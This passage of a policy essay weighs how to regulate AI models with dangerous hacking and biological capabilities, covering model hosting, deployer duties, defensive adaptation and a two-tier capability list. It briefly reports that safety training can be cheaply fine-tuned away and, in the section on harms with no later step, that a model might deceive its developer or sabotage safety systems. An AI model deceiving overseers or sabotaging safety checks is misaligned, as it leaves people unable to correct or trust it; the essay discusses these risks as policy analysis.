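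A large host could pay that, or several hosts could share the results, and government testers could supply some of them. The host would then treat each altered version as at least as dangerous as its original. An altered version could be more dangerous, because someone could retrain Kimi K3.1 Pro to restore the hacking skill that Moonshot removed. An uploader might hide which model they started from, but light fine-tuning leaves most weights close to their old values, so comparing the weights would often reveal the original.

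### Mirrors, foreign hosts and wrongful removals

The obvious objection is that people will get the file somewhere else. They could download a copy from another site, called a *mirror*, or use a file-sharing network, which needs no central site. AlgorithmWatch notes that deepfake tools already circulate through Telegram and Discord. Chinese developers can publish on Alibaba's repository, ModelScope. A government could order internet providers to block a foreign site, but people can get around a block fairly easily.

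How much harm a host can prevent by removing a model depends on who would have misused it. Suppose that removing a model from the main repositories stops 90% of casual users and 20% of skilled criminals. If 1,000 casual users would each have caused $10,000 of harm, removal prevents $9 million of the $10 million. If five criminal groups would each have caused $10 million, it prevents only $10 million of the $50 million. Fake nudes are mostly a problem of casual users, since teenagers with a phone can make them, while a major cyberattack is closer to the criminal case. So even if hosts were very successful against deepfakes, they would be less effective against hacking.

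Removal also harms honest users. If a host faces fines for leaving up a dangerous model but no penalty for deleting a harmless one, it will delete too many. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of Hugging Face's models would flag about 29,000. Security researchers would be especially likely to have their work removed, because a tool for finding flaws looks like a tool for exploiting them. A law could limit the harm by punishing hosts only for ignoring an official test result, giving uploaders a quick appeal, and allowing gated access for people with a good reason to use the model.

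According to The Next Web, defenders of open source argue that a repository neither builds these tools nor sells them for abuse, and that the reasoning for holding it responsible would also make any cloud provider responsible for its customers. This is a good argument against making hosts liable for everything their users do, but it is much weaker once a host has a specific, reliable warning about a specific file.

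### Cases 3 and 4

No host can stop the foreign laboratory in Case 3 from putting its weights on its own website. But a laboratory that gives its model away usually wants businesses to adopt it, and businesses prefer a familiar repository. If the main repositories accepted models this capable only after an independent test, the laboratory would have a commercial reason to get its model tested, even if no regulator could fine it. If the model failed, the laboratory could still publish it elsewhere, but the model would attract fewer users and more suspicion. The rule would stop working if a repository without it became just as popular, so the large hosts would need to adopt the rule together.

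The app maker in Case 4 is much more exposed to these controls because it has to run its altered model somewhere, reach customers and take their money. Suppose it sells a programming assistant built on a model with a dangerous hacking ability. An app store that read only the app's description would approve it, but one that asked which model the app used could look up the model's test result and require safeguards against attacks. The cloud company could do the same before renting chips to the app maker. A legitimate business that had spent $1,000 altering the model would probably comply or switch to a safer one.

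A criminal app maker could run the model on its own hardware and sell access on Telegram for cryptocurrency. After downloading the model, it would have very little contact with any of these services. The best chance of stopping the app maker would have come earlier, when the repository decided whether to offer the original model to everyone.

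## Duties on deployers and users, and defences outside the model

Once a criminal has downloaded a model, lawmakers can do very little about the model itself. They can still put duties on businesses that deploy AI, punish people who misuse it, and control the later steps that an attack requires, such as buying synthetic DNA. They can also pay for defences that make attacks less likely to succeed. None of these measures depends on who built the model or what it cost.

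### Texas's HB 1709

One of the most prominent American attempts to regulate the use of AI aimed to prevent discrimination rather than catastrophe. HB 1709, Capriglione's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, dealt with AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. Companies that developed, distributed or used these systems would have had to write risk management plans and impact assessments. According to DataGuidance, deployers would have had to assess each high-risk system every year.

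Ball and Ramakrishnan objected that the bill defined decisions far too broadly. The definition covered anything that could materially affect someone's access to a job or service, including small choices made before the final one. If a small firm advertised a vacancy on social media, the site's algorithm would determine who saw the advertisement, which would affect who applied. The firm might therefore need an impact assessment and a risk management plan just to post it. The same might be true if the firm asked a language model to help write the job description.

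The example is weaker than it looks because Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves say the bill exempted companies that the federal Small Business Administration classes as small. According to DataGuidance, small businesses lost this exemption if they engaged in "activities directly regulated by the bill", so the bill might still have covered some of them.

Larger employers also advertise jobs, and the cost could have been considerable. If 10,000 companies each used five covered tools and spent 40 hours a year assessing each one, the work would occupy 1,250 full-time employees for a total of 2 million hours a year, without checking whether any model could attack a power grid.

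Texas passed a different bill, HB 149, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* says its obligations are fewer and much narrower than those in Colorado's AI law. Colorado then replaced its law before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the governor signed the new law on 14 May and that it will apply from January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. The new law drops the general duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps disclosure and record-keeping duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

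Both states backed away from broad paperwork duties. That is a good reason to avoid such duties, but not to reject a narrow rule about dangerous uses.

### Flaws that deployers can't find

Ball and Ramakrishnan's other objection applies to narrow rules too. A model may learn to deceive people during training, and a bank that later uses the model on its website is very unlikely to notice. The bank may itself be the victim, since some of the behaviour that worries researchers, such as blackmail and fraud, would be aimed at a model's own users. Lawmakers would also have to predict which uses will be dangerous, though new models may have uses that nobody has thought of.

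This is a strong argument against relying on deployers alone. But a deployer controls who can use its service, what records it keeps, and which other software the model can reach. The law could hold deployers responsible for these choices and leave flaws from training to the developer.

### Rules that don't depend on the builder

Use-based rules have a big advantage over compute and spending thresholds, because they don't go out of date when training gets cheaper. A law could require anyone selling access to a model with a listed hacking ability to verify customers, keep logs and block attacks. It would apply to the large developer in Case 1 and the app maker in Case 4, and would still apply if 10,000 app makers were using models from developers that no regulator had heard of.

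The law would cover the app maker because it sells the service, however little it spent on altering the model. The app maker could rely on the original model's test results unless its changes might have made the model more dangerous.

The start-up in Case 2 and the foreign laboratory in Case 3 would have no duties under such a law until they offered a service themselves. If the laboratory only published its model's weights, the law would cover honest businesses that used them but not criminals who ran them privately.

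Criminal law is supposed to deal with those people. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) says that governments may need to criminalise certain harmful uses, though many, such as identity fraud, are already crimes. But punishment deters only people who expect to get caught and have something to lose. The paper notes that terrorist groups may fear retaliation less than governments do. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* adds that nobody else can detect misuse of a model running on someone's own hardware. Criminal penalties should therefore work much better against someone selling an illegal app than against a terrorist group, which is the greater worry.

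### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish *adaptation*, which reduces the harm from a capability once it has spread, from measures that change which capabilities exist or who can get them. They compare this with climate policy, where countries cut emissions and also build flood defences. They consider limits on a fixed capability impractical and undesirable once small developers and individuals can reach it. They think limits based on relative performance, which would continue to apply to the leaders, may stay workable for longer, but only alongside adaptation.

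Adaptation can take the form of *avoidance*, which makes people less likely to attempt an attack, *defence*, which makes an attack less likely to succeed, or *remedy*, which reduces the damage if it succeeds. For a cyberattack on a power grid, these might be international agreements to prosecute attackers, software that finds and repairs flaws, and practice at restarting the grid.

The three multiply. If *n* groups attempt an attack each year, each succeeds with probability *q*, and a success causes damage *D*, the expected yearly damage is

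*n* × *q* × *D*.

Even if a society adapts a great deal, the expected damage can still rise if the capability spreads faster. Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of causing $500 million of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. Three measures that each halve one of these figures would together cut it to $12.5 million. But if a downloadable model then made attempts ten times as common, it would rise to $125 million, more than at the start.

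### Screening DNA orders

Some attacks require a step that has nothing to do with AI. Someone building a virus from a design, for example, will usually need DNA from a company that makes it to order. Before filling an order, the company can compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks work equally well whether the customer got help from a leading developer's model, a downloaded one or a textbook.

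Screening DNA orders works only if nearly every supplier does it. If nine out of ten equally popular suppliers screen their orders, an attacker who picks one at random has a 90% chance of facing a check, but an attacker who knows which supplier doesn't screen can avoid checks by ordering there. Attackers might also split an order among several companies, or use a model to design something dangerous that doesn't closely resemble anything on the screening list. Even so, inspecting every DNA supplier is far easier than inspecting everyone with a capable computer.

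### Adaptation buffers

These defences take time to build. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner proposed treating the diffusion lag as an *adaptation buffer*, time to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do.

To defend against hacking, Toner suggests training infrastructure operators, building new defensive tools with the best models, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. Toner's suggestions for defending against biological weapons include DNA screening like that in President Biden's AI executive order, which President Trump later revoked, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better disease monitoring. Toner isn't an expert in either field and offers these suggestions as a sketch.

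Developers and researchers can also lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases so that attackers get the capability later. Researchers can forecast the capability earlier, for example by running trials of how much current models help novices with biological work. A rule on leading developers could help with both, and it would only need to keep a capability scarce for long enough to prepare defences.

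### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried something like this with Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. The public couldn't use it. In June Anthropic added about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

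The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. These figures come from companies with a reason to make the project look good, but Mozilla did ship the fixes.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting known flaws. The evidence was much less clear on how far it had improved at finding flaws. Records of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage, so some of the increase may have come from spending more on the search. In curl, a heavily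 checked program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Epoch AI's doubt is partly good news for defenders. If older models could have found many of the same flaws with the same budget, defenders don't have to wait for a leading developer to share its newest model.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The record is worse for *open-source* software, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic searched this software for vulnerabilities itself and publishes a running count. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

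| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 640 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 97. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the remaining 4,458 reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. Two days after the November count, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched an even newer Anthropic model in government tests on simulated networks. So the buffer lasted about seven months, and when it ended, as far as Anthropic knew, seven out of eight reported flaws were still unpatched.

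The true position is probably somewhat better, because some reports were wrong or duplicated others, and Anthropic may have missed some fixes and can't count everything its partners fixed in their own products. But patches only protect people once they are installed.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) was harsher, counting only 217 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traced the difference to what each side counted. The 217 includes only entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as "fixed", while the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. Cornelißen also pointed out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has a commercial interest too.

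VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could trace to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The low count could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time. Deciding between these explanations would require a comparison group of similar flaws that nobody reported.

Checking the findings seems to be a large part of the problem. Outside security firms had examined only 6,376 of 37,966 findings, and confirmed 94% of those they examined. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them. VulnCheck reports that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down.

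Sending maintainers fewer, better reports may help. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Cornelißen's own small scanning project checked all 120 of its findings before reporting them, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The sample is tiny and self-reported, but it suggests that governments should pay for people to check and repair flaws before paying for more searching.

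Publishing a fix can also help attackers. GLM-5.3, for example, built attacks from Firefox's public fixes. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that projects must therefore release patches faster. The industry usually keeps a flaw private for up to 90 days, about half of a six-month buffer.

### Harms with no later step to guard

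Adaptation works best when an attacker still needs something after getting the model, such as DNA or an unpatched computer. Some harms have no such step. A model that deceives its developer during training or sabotages the company's safety systems can cause harm before it has a deployer or an outside user. Toner says the buffer argument doesn't apply to AI systems taking control, because people have long experience of dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none of machines more capable than themselves. Those risks are a reason to keep rules on the leading developers, no matter how good outside defences become.

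In other cases the step exists but people can't guard it in time. A hospital, for example, may depend on equipment that nobody can update without taking it out of service. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, or that a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on the known harms of smoking.

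### Rules against owning a model

If defence is too slow, a government might try to forbid people from having the most dangerous models. Toner explains why this would become steadily more intrusive by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were enforceable partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. Nothing comparable limits access to a downloaded model once it can run on an ordinary gaming computer.

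Suppose 10 million people own a computer that can run a forbidden model, and 100 of them plan an attack. A monitoring programme that caught 90 of the 100 and wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 of the others would flag about 10,000 innocent people. Over 99% of the people it flagged would be innocent, and the government would have to monitor all 10 million computers.

Delaying publication for a few months is much less intrusive, because it restricts a developer and doesn't require searching private computers. Criminal law could instead punish possession only when prosecutors can prove that the owner intended a serious crime, as some laws on burglary tools do. This would spare researchers and hobbyists, but police would usually need other evidence of the plan to know whose computer to search.

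## Proposals that combine a frontier tier with capability-triggered baseline rules

Long before a dangerous model reaches millions of private computers, a leading developer has usually built an equally capable one, and other companies have published, hosted or sold it. A law could give these two groups different duties. A *frontier tier* would require the leading developers to look for new dangers and report what they find. A *baseline tier* would put lighter duties on anyone who develops, hosts or deploys a model that poses a danger regulators already know about. A list of dangerous capabilities, each with its own test, would link the two tiers.

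No legislature has enacted this whole design, but *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, points out that many regulators already combine rules for several stages of a product's life.

### From one company's discovery to a rule for everyone

A company would enter the frontier tier because of its size, for example by spending more than $1 billion a year on AI development. Size is the right trigger because nobody can write a test for an undiscovered danger. The company would have to examine all its models, including those it uses only internally, for serious new abilities in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, and report any worrying result to a government evaluator within days. Leading developers already do some of this voluntarily. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several announced in 2025 that new models had set off early-warning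 alerts, or that they couldn't rule out a dangerous capability.

Leading developers' duty to search for dangerous capabilities has to be broad. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend in *From Principles to Rules* that regulators mostly start with high-level principles and closely watch how developers follow them, because the risks are poorly understood and developers know most about how to reduce them. Specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date. They expect regulation to become more rule-based over time, and a list of capability-triggered rules would make that change one danger at a time. Leading developers would follow a principle such as "find out what your models make possible", while everyone else would get a specific question and a specific test. This suits small companies, because the case for principles depends on developers being able to cope with regulatory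 uncertainty, which a start-up with a dozen employees probably can't do as OpenAI can.

After a report, an evaluator such as CAISI or AISI would try to reproduce the result. If it succeeded, it would build a test and propose an entry for the list. An entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Harm | At least $500 million of damage from an attack on an electricity network |
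| Ability | Breaking into a power company's control network without human help |
| Level | Success in at least half of twenty attempts on a simulated network, with 48 hours and $500 for each |
| Screening | A $2,000 set of short hacking tasks, for any new model that scores above a stated level on ordinary programming tests |
| Developer's duties | Take the full test if the screening is positive. If the model meets the level, notify the regulator, protect the weights and don't publish them |
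| Host's duties | Offer the model only to approved users who have identified themselves |
| Deployer's duties | Verify customers, keep logs and block attacks |
| Expiry | After three years, unless the regulator renews the entry |

The programming score exempts most developers from even the inexpensive test, and ordinary users would have no duties. Lawmakers often exempt small firms completely. Bommasani and colleagues note, for example, that American businesses with revenue under $500,000 are exempt from some record-keeping rules. The baseline tier couldn't exempt small firms without also exempting the app maker in Case 4, so it has to keep each duty inexpensive.

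### Who adds, revises and removes an entry

The legislature would decide which kinds of harm count and how much risk is acceptable. The evaluator would measure what models can do, and a separate regulator would decide whether to list a capability. Separating these jobs makes it harder for opponents of a rule to pressure the evaluator.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of an OpenAI proposal of the same name, Khan (2026) argues that an agency changing binding rules needs to give notice, take public comments and explain its reasons. This process protects against capture and lets companies plan. But American rulemaking often takes more than a year, while recent hacking capabilities have reached open-weight models in four to seven months.

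American drug law lets the government put a new drug under temporary control after 30 days' notice, for up to two years with a possible third, while it completes the slower ordinary procedure. A provisional AI entry could take effect just as quickly and lapse after a year if the regulator hadn't finished the full process.

The evaluator would rerun each test every year against current defences. The regulator could then remove an entry if models that met the test could no longer cause the harm, perhaps because power companies had fixed the weaknesses. It shouldn't remove an entry merely because newer models are more capable, which is the problem with the EU's relative definition. It could also relax an entry in stages. Once several equally capable models are free to download, forbidding the release of another achieves little, but it still makes sense for businesses selling access to keep logs.

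### How close the real proposals come

Three leading developers published plans for federal legislation in June 2026: OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, and Anthropic's framework, whose thresholds critics later disputed. Americans for Responsible Innovation followed in August with *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. In September, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposed basing access to a model on how dangerous it is.

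| Proposal | Trigger | Main duties | Open weights | Enforcer | Capability-triggered baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million a year on training | Safety framework that meets federal standards, government examination, quarterly reports on automated AI research | No separate rule | Federal regulator, with courts reviewing emergency orders | No |
| OpenAI | Being a frontier developer, with thresholds left undefined | Government evaluation before release, yearly outside audit | No separate rule | CAISI evaluates but can't block a release | No |
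| Anthropic | 10^25 FLOP, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Testing, outside evaluation, risk reports every six months | No separate rule | Federal agency, possibly only through the courts | No |
| Google | 10^26 FLOP, until a capability standard replaces it | Published framework, yearly audit, statement of compliance before release | No separate rule for frontier models | Industry-funded body under a federal agency | Possibly a capability trigger, but no lighter tier |
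| Toh and Jain | Capability, autonomy, field of use, or purpose and safety record | Identity checks, logging and vetting that increase with danger | Free in the bottom tier, forbidden in the top one | Independent evaluation body | Yes, but only for access |

ARI's plan would create the strongest frontier tier among the four American blueprints. Government examiners would check each covered company continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks, and the duties would extend to models that a company uses only internally. Companies would have four business days to report any major change in how much AI automates their research. ARI wants the regulator to eventually define frontier models by capability. But the start-up in Case 2, which spends $30 million a year in total, would remain outside the tier unless the regulator also dropped the spending test.

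OpenAI would use capability thresholds only to decide which frontier developers need periodic outside assessments. The closest it comes to a baseline duty is a rule barring the government from using frontier systems that haven't undergone a recognised safety evaluation. Anthropic would have a national institute issue guidance as models crossed hacking thresholds. It would also require DNA suppliers to screen orders and infrastructure operators to install patches on a schedule. But nobody would have to test the start-up's model, so the institute might never learn that the model had crossed a threshold.

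Google's plan is the hardest to classify. It would use a new capability standard based on whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The plan would not create a lighter tier for known dangers, whether that standard stayed fixed or moved with the frontier. If it stayed fixed, the start-up would eventually meet it and have to join the new regulatory body, with the same published framework and yearly audit as Google. If it moved, the start-up would have no new duties, because Google wants existing law to handle everything below the frontier.

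Toh and Jain come closest. They give a system the highest tier that any of four measures indicates:

*T* = max(*T*_capability, *T*_autonomy, *T*_field, *T*_purpose and safety).

Dangerous-capability tests matter most at the boundary of the top tier, so a small budget wouldn't exempt the start-up or the app maker. A developer that wants to publish weights would also have to show that its safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning. This is sensible because researchers undid the safety training of one 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200.

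But taking the highest score also puts harmless systems in the top tier. Taken literally, the rule would place a modest model sold for use in running financial markets there because of its field, even if the model couldn't help with any attack. Toh and Jain's plan also doesn't require anyone to search for new dangers, so it would still need something like ARI's frontier tier.

A few other proposals also reach small developers. The Center for AI Policy's earlier model bill, described in thezvi's *RTFB*, defined its lowest tier as systems without capabilities likely to pose major security risks. Initially this meant any system trained with less than 10^24 FLOP, half of what the start-up used. ControlAI's proposal would require a license to build applications on approved models, granted automatically if the applicant hadn't made the model significantly more capable. A liability bill from the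 Future of Life Institute (2026) covers models that work in at least two areas of thinking and could, without meaningful human control, cause death, serious injury, severe psychological harm or major disruption to infrastructure. A court can apply that definition after somebody has suffered harm, but it would be a poor trigger for duties before release because almost any popular chatbot might qualify.

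The major blueprints leave out a baseline tier, probably because it would be hard to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Start-ups don't already test for dangers that other companies found, so a law requiring them to would go beyond industry practice and be harder to pass. The idea does have some support in Washington. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) calls for capability-based definitions and for managing the risks of both frontier and non-frontier AI.

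### The parallel with banks

Bank regulators have used two tiers of rules for years. Under Basel III, the international standard that countries adopted after the 2008 financial crisis, a bank normally needs shareholders' capital equal to at least 7% of its risk-adjusted assets. The most important global banks need an extra 1 to 3.5 percentage points, because their failure could bring down others.

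*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) applies this to AI by proposing stricter rules for "systemically important" AI institutions. The plan focuses on models that leading laboratories use internally, so it borrows the surcharge more than the common rules. Its government clearinghouse would fit the combined design very well. Anyone who found a danger would report it to the clearinghouse, which would pass it to a group responsible for defence, with a response agreed in advance. The clearinghouse could also notice when the same method of bypassing safeguards worked at two laboratories, which each might miss on its own.

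Banking also has a useful way to limit lenient self-assessment. Some banks calculate their own risk-adjusted assets, but under the latest rules the result can't fall below 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank calculates $60 billion, regulators use $72.5 billion. An AI regulator could similarly refuse to let a developer's result on its own test outweigh a much worse result on the official one.

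The parallel with banking does not justify lighter duties in the baseline tier. A small bank gets lighter rules because its failure would do less damage, but the start-up's model may be just as good at attacking a power grid as the large developer's was. The case for lighter duties is instead that, by the time the start-up catches up, regulators know what to test for and defenders have had time to prepare. If defenders haven't prepared, that case is weak, and the baseline rules for that capability should stay strict.

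Mehta adds other differences between banking and AI. An auditor can check whether a bank's accounts balance, but there is no equivalent check for capability. Investors constantly reprice a bank's risk, whereas no market does this for a laboratory. AI also changes within weeks or months, while a credit cycle lasts several years. In a crisis, a central bank can lend to a failing bank, but nobody can do anything comparable once a dangerous model has spread.

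### One hacking capability over three years

Suppose that in February of the first year, the large developer in Case 1 discovers that an unreleased model can break into a power company's control network, as in the example entry. It releases the model in July. The following January, the foreign laboratory in Case 3 publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The start-up matches that capability in January of the third year, 18 months after the first release. That March, the app maker spends $1,000 altering the foreign laboratory's model and sells it as a programming assistant.

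Under the combined rule, the large developer reports the capability in February and the evaluator confirms it in March. Power companies then get a confidential warning ten months before anyone can download the capability. If the test takes five months to build, as Zero Energy did, a provisional entry can take effect in July.

A company-only rule could produce the same early warning, but it would never create duties for anyone else. Under a capability-only rule, nobody has to search for an unlisted danger. Suppose outside researchers notice this one in September, two months after the release. Power companies then get four months' warning before the weights come out in January of the second year. If the test again takes five months, the entry takes effect in February, a month after the weights come out.

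| Year | Who | Company-only rule | Capability-only rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large developer | Search for dangers and report them | No duty for this capability | Search and report, then restrict the model from July |
| 2 | Large developer | Keep searching | Restrict the listed model from February | Keep searching and restrict the listed model |
| 2 | Foreign laboratory | None | None when it publishes in January | Test first, and don't publish if the model meets the level |
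| 2 | Hosting platforms | None | Limit downloads from February | Limit downloads from the first day |
| 3 | Large developer | Keep searching | Restrict listed models | Keep searching and restrict listed models |
| 3 | Start-up | None | Test, notify, protect the weights, monitor customers | Same as capability-only |
| 3 | App maker | None | Verify customers, keep logs, block attacks | Same as capability-only |

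By the third year, the combined rule and the capability-only rule treat the smaller companies identically. For this one danger, the frontier tier gave defenders six more months of warning and put the entry in place seven months earlier. Both mattered because the weights came out between the earlier and later dates. Unlike the capability-only rule, the frontier tier also keeps the large developer looking for the next danger.

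The start-up's costs would be small. It would pay $2,000 for the screening and perhaps $25,000 for a full test shared with other developers, about 0.09% of its yearly spending. Monitoring customers would cost extra. The app maker could look up the foreign laboratory's model, see that it met the test, and add safeguards or switch to a safer model.

None of the three rules would stop a criminal who downloaded the weights from the laboratory's website in January of the second year. By the end of the third year, though, the evaluator might find that models which once succeeded in 80% of attempts now succeed in 10% because power companies have fixed their networks. The regulator could then let developers publish such models. The evaluator's simulated network would need to resemble that of an ordinary power company, not the best-defended one. Otherwise, the entry would be removed while most companies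 were still exposed.

### A list that only grows

The list would tend to grow, because an official who removes an entry shortly before an attack will be blamed, while one who keeps a useless entry will only get complaints. If the regulator added three entries a year and never removed any, a developer might need to run 30 screening tests on each model after ten years, at a cost of $60,000 per model.

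Expiry dates would help. If entries lasted three years and the regulator renewed half of them each time, the list would level off at

9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 18 entries,

or $36,000 of screening. That is still a lot for a university laboratory, so the evaluator should combine overlapping tests where it can. Automatic expiry also has a danger of its own, since an entry might lapse through neglect or lobbying. The evaluator could have the power to extend one for a year by publishing a fresh result showing that the attack still works.

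ARI takes nearly the opposite approach. Regulators could add areas of risk but not summarily remove one, and safety standards could never fall below a level already set. That is reasonable for broad areas of risk at a handful of rich companies, but not for a list of specific tests that binds start-ups. ARI does allow technical standards to loosen if safety science improves and the public stays equally safe. The list could follow the same principle, with regulators allowed to remove a test if doing so doesn't reduce safety.

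### A list that criminals can read

Announcing that models can now break into power companies might give someone the idea of using one that way, but it would usually add little risk because developers and government testers already publish similar results. A register of which models meet the test is more worrying because it would help criminals choose one.

The government could keep everything secret. President Trump's June executive order called for a classified process to identify the frontier models it covers, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). That may work for a few companies in regular contact with officials, but a start-up can't comply with a test it doesn't know about. It would be better to publish the harm, the capability level and the screening test, and keep the details of the full test secret. Registered hosts and deployers could look up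 individual models without getting the whole register, though some of it would leak anyway. For biological weapons, even describing the capability too precisely could help someone make them, so those entries should stay vague and small developers should get private advice about them.

### Developers abroad and incumbents at home

A regulator may have no way to make the foreign laboratory take the test. Toh and Jain admit that some developers in some countries will publish anyway, and claim only that their plan would make this rarer and more expensive. In such cases, the plan would have to rely mainly on the duties of hosts and deployers.

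A shared international test would also help. The Basel Committee sets banking standards that each country's own regulators apply. Google similarly suggests that governments recognise one another's checks on frontier models. If the laboratory could take one test that Britain, the EU and the United States all accepted, it would have much less reason to refuse. But such an agreement wouldn't influence a developer that doesn't want customers there.

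Leading developers could also use the list against their rivals. Because they find most of the dangers, they could push for entries that a monitored service can easily satisfy but published weights cannot. Google's proposed regulator would make this easier by having industry representatives on its board. The testers could be compromised too, since the industry funds them. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) recalls that before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that gave top ratings to their shaky mortgage securities.

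The combined design has some protection against this because an entry binds the company that reported the danger before it binds anyone else. Leading developers should be able to submit evidence but not vote, and the evaluator should reproduce every result itself. Mehta would also make officials wait before taking jobs at AI companies and disclose private meetings with them. ARI would send testers' fees through a fund the regulator controls and limit how much of a tester's income could come from one developer. These measures are worth having, but a regulator without its own experts would still depend on the companies to interpret the results.

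Khan worries that a start-up would face "a tollbooth" when it grew into the frontier tier. The baseline tier might ease the transition, since the start-up would already know how to test its models and report to the regulator. Phasing in the heavier duties over two years would also help.

### Federal law could freeze one tier and forbid the other

Congress could easily block the combined design by accident. The FRONTIER Act might do so, because officials could raise its size thresholds but not lower them, and because it might stop states from requiring incident reports from smaller developers. That would leave a narrow frontier tier and no baseline tier, and states could not add one.

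OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks". A state law covering the start-up's model would address the same risk, hacking, but would apply to a company that the federal law doesn't cover. Khan expects years of litigation over the phrase, and warns that if Congress overrides state laws before federal tests and standards exist, neither set of rules will be working in the meantime.

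Anthropic's June framework would limit federal override more carefully, to specific functions such as testing *covered* models for catastrophic risks, which seems to leave other models to the states. The company's later draft bill would override state laws more broadly. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* set strict conditions for any override but treated the federal claim as stronger for hacking and weapons. ARI's full blueprint is clearer, since complying with federal law would satisfy a state's rule only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. No federal duty would cover the start-up, so a state could impose its own.

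The usual argument for overriding state laws is that companies can't follow fifty different sets of rules, and this is somewhat persuasive for a baseline tier that covers small companies. Congress could address the problem by requiring every state to use one federal list of dangerous capabilities and one set of tests, while letting each state enforce the duties. Until that list exists, a state that wanted a baseline tier could start with one or two hacking capabilities and use tests that government evaluators have already built.
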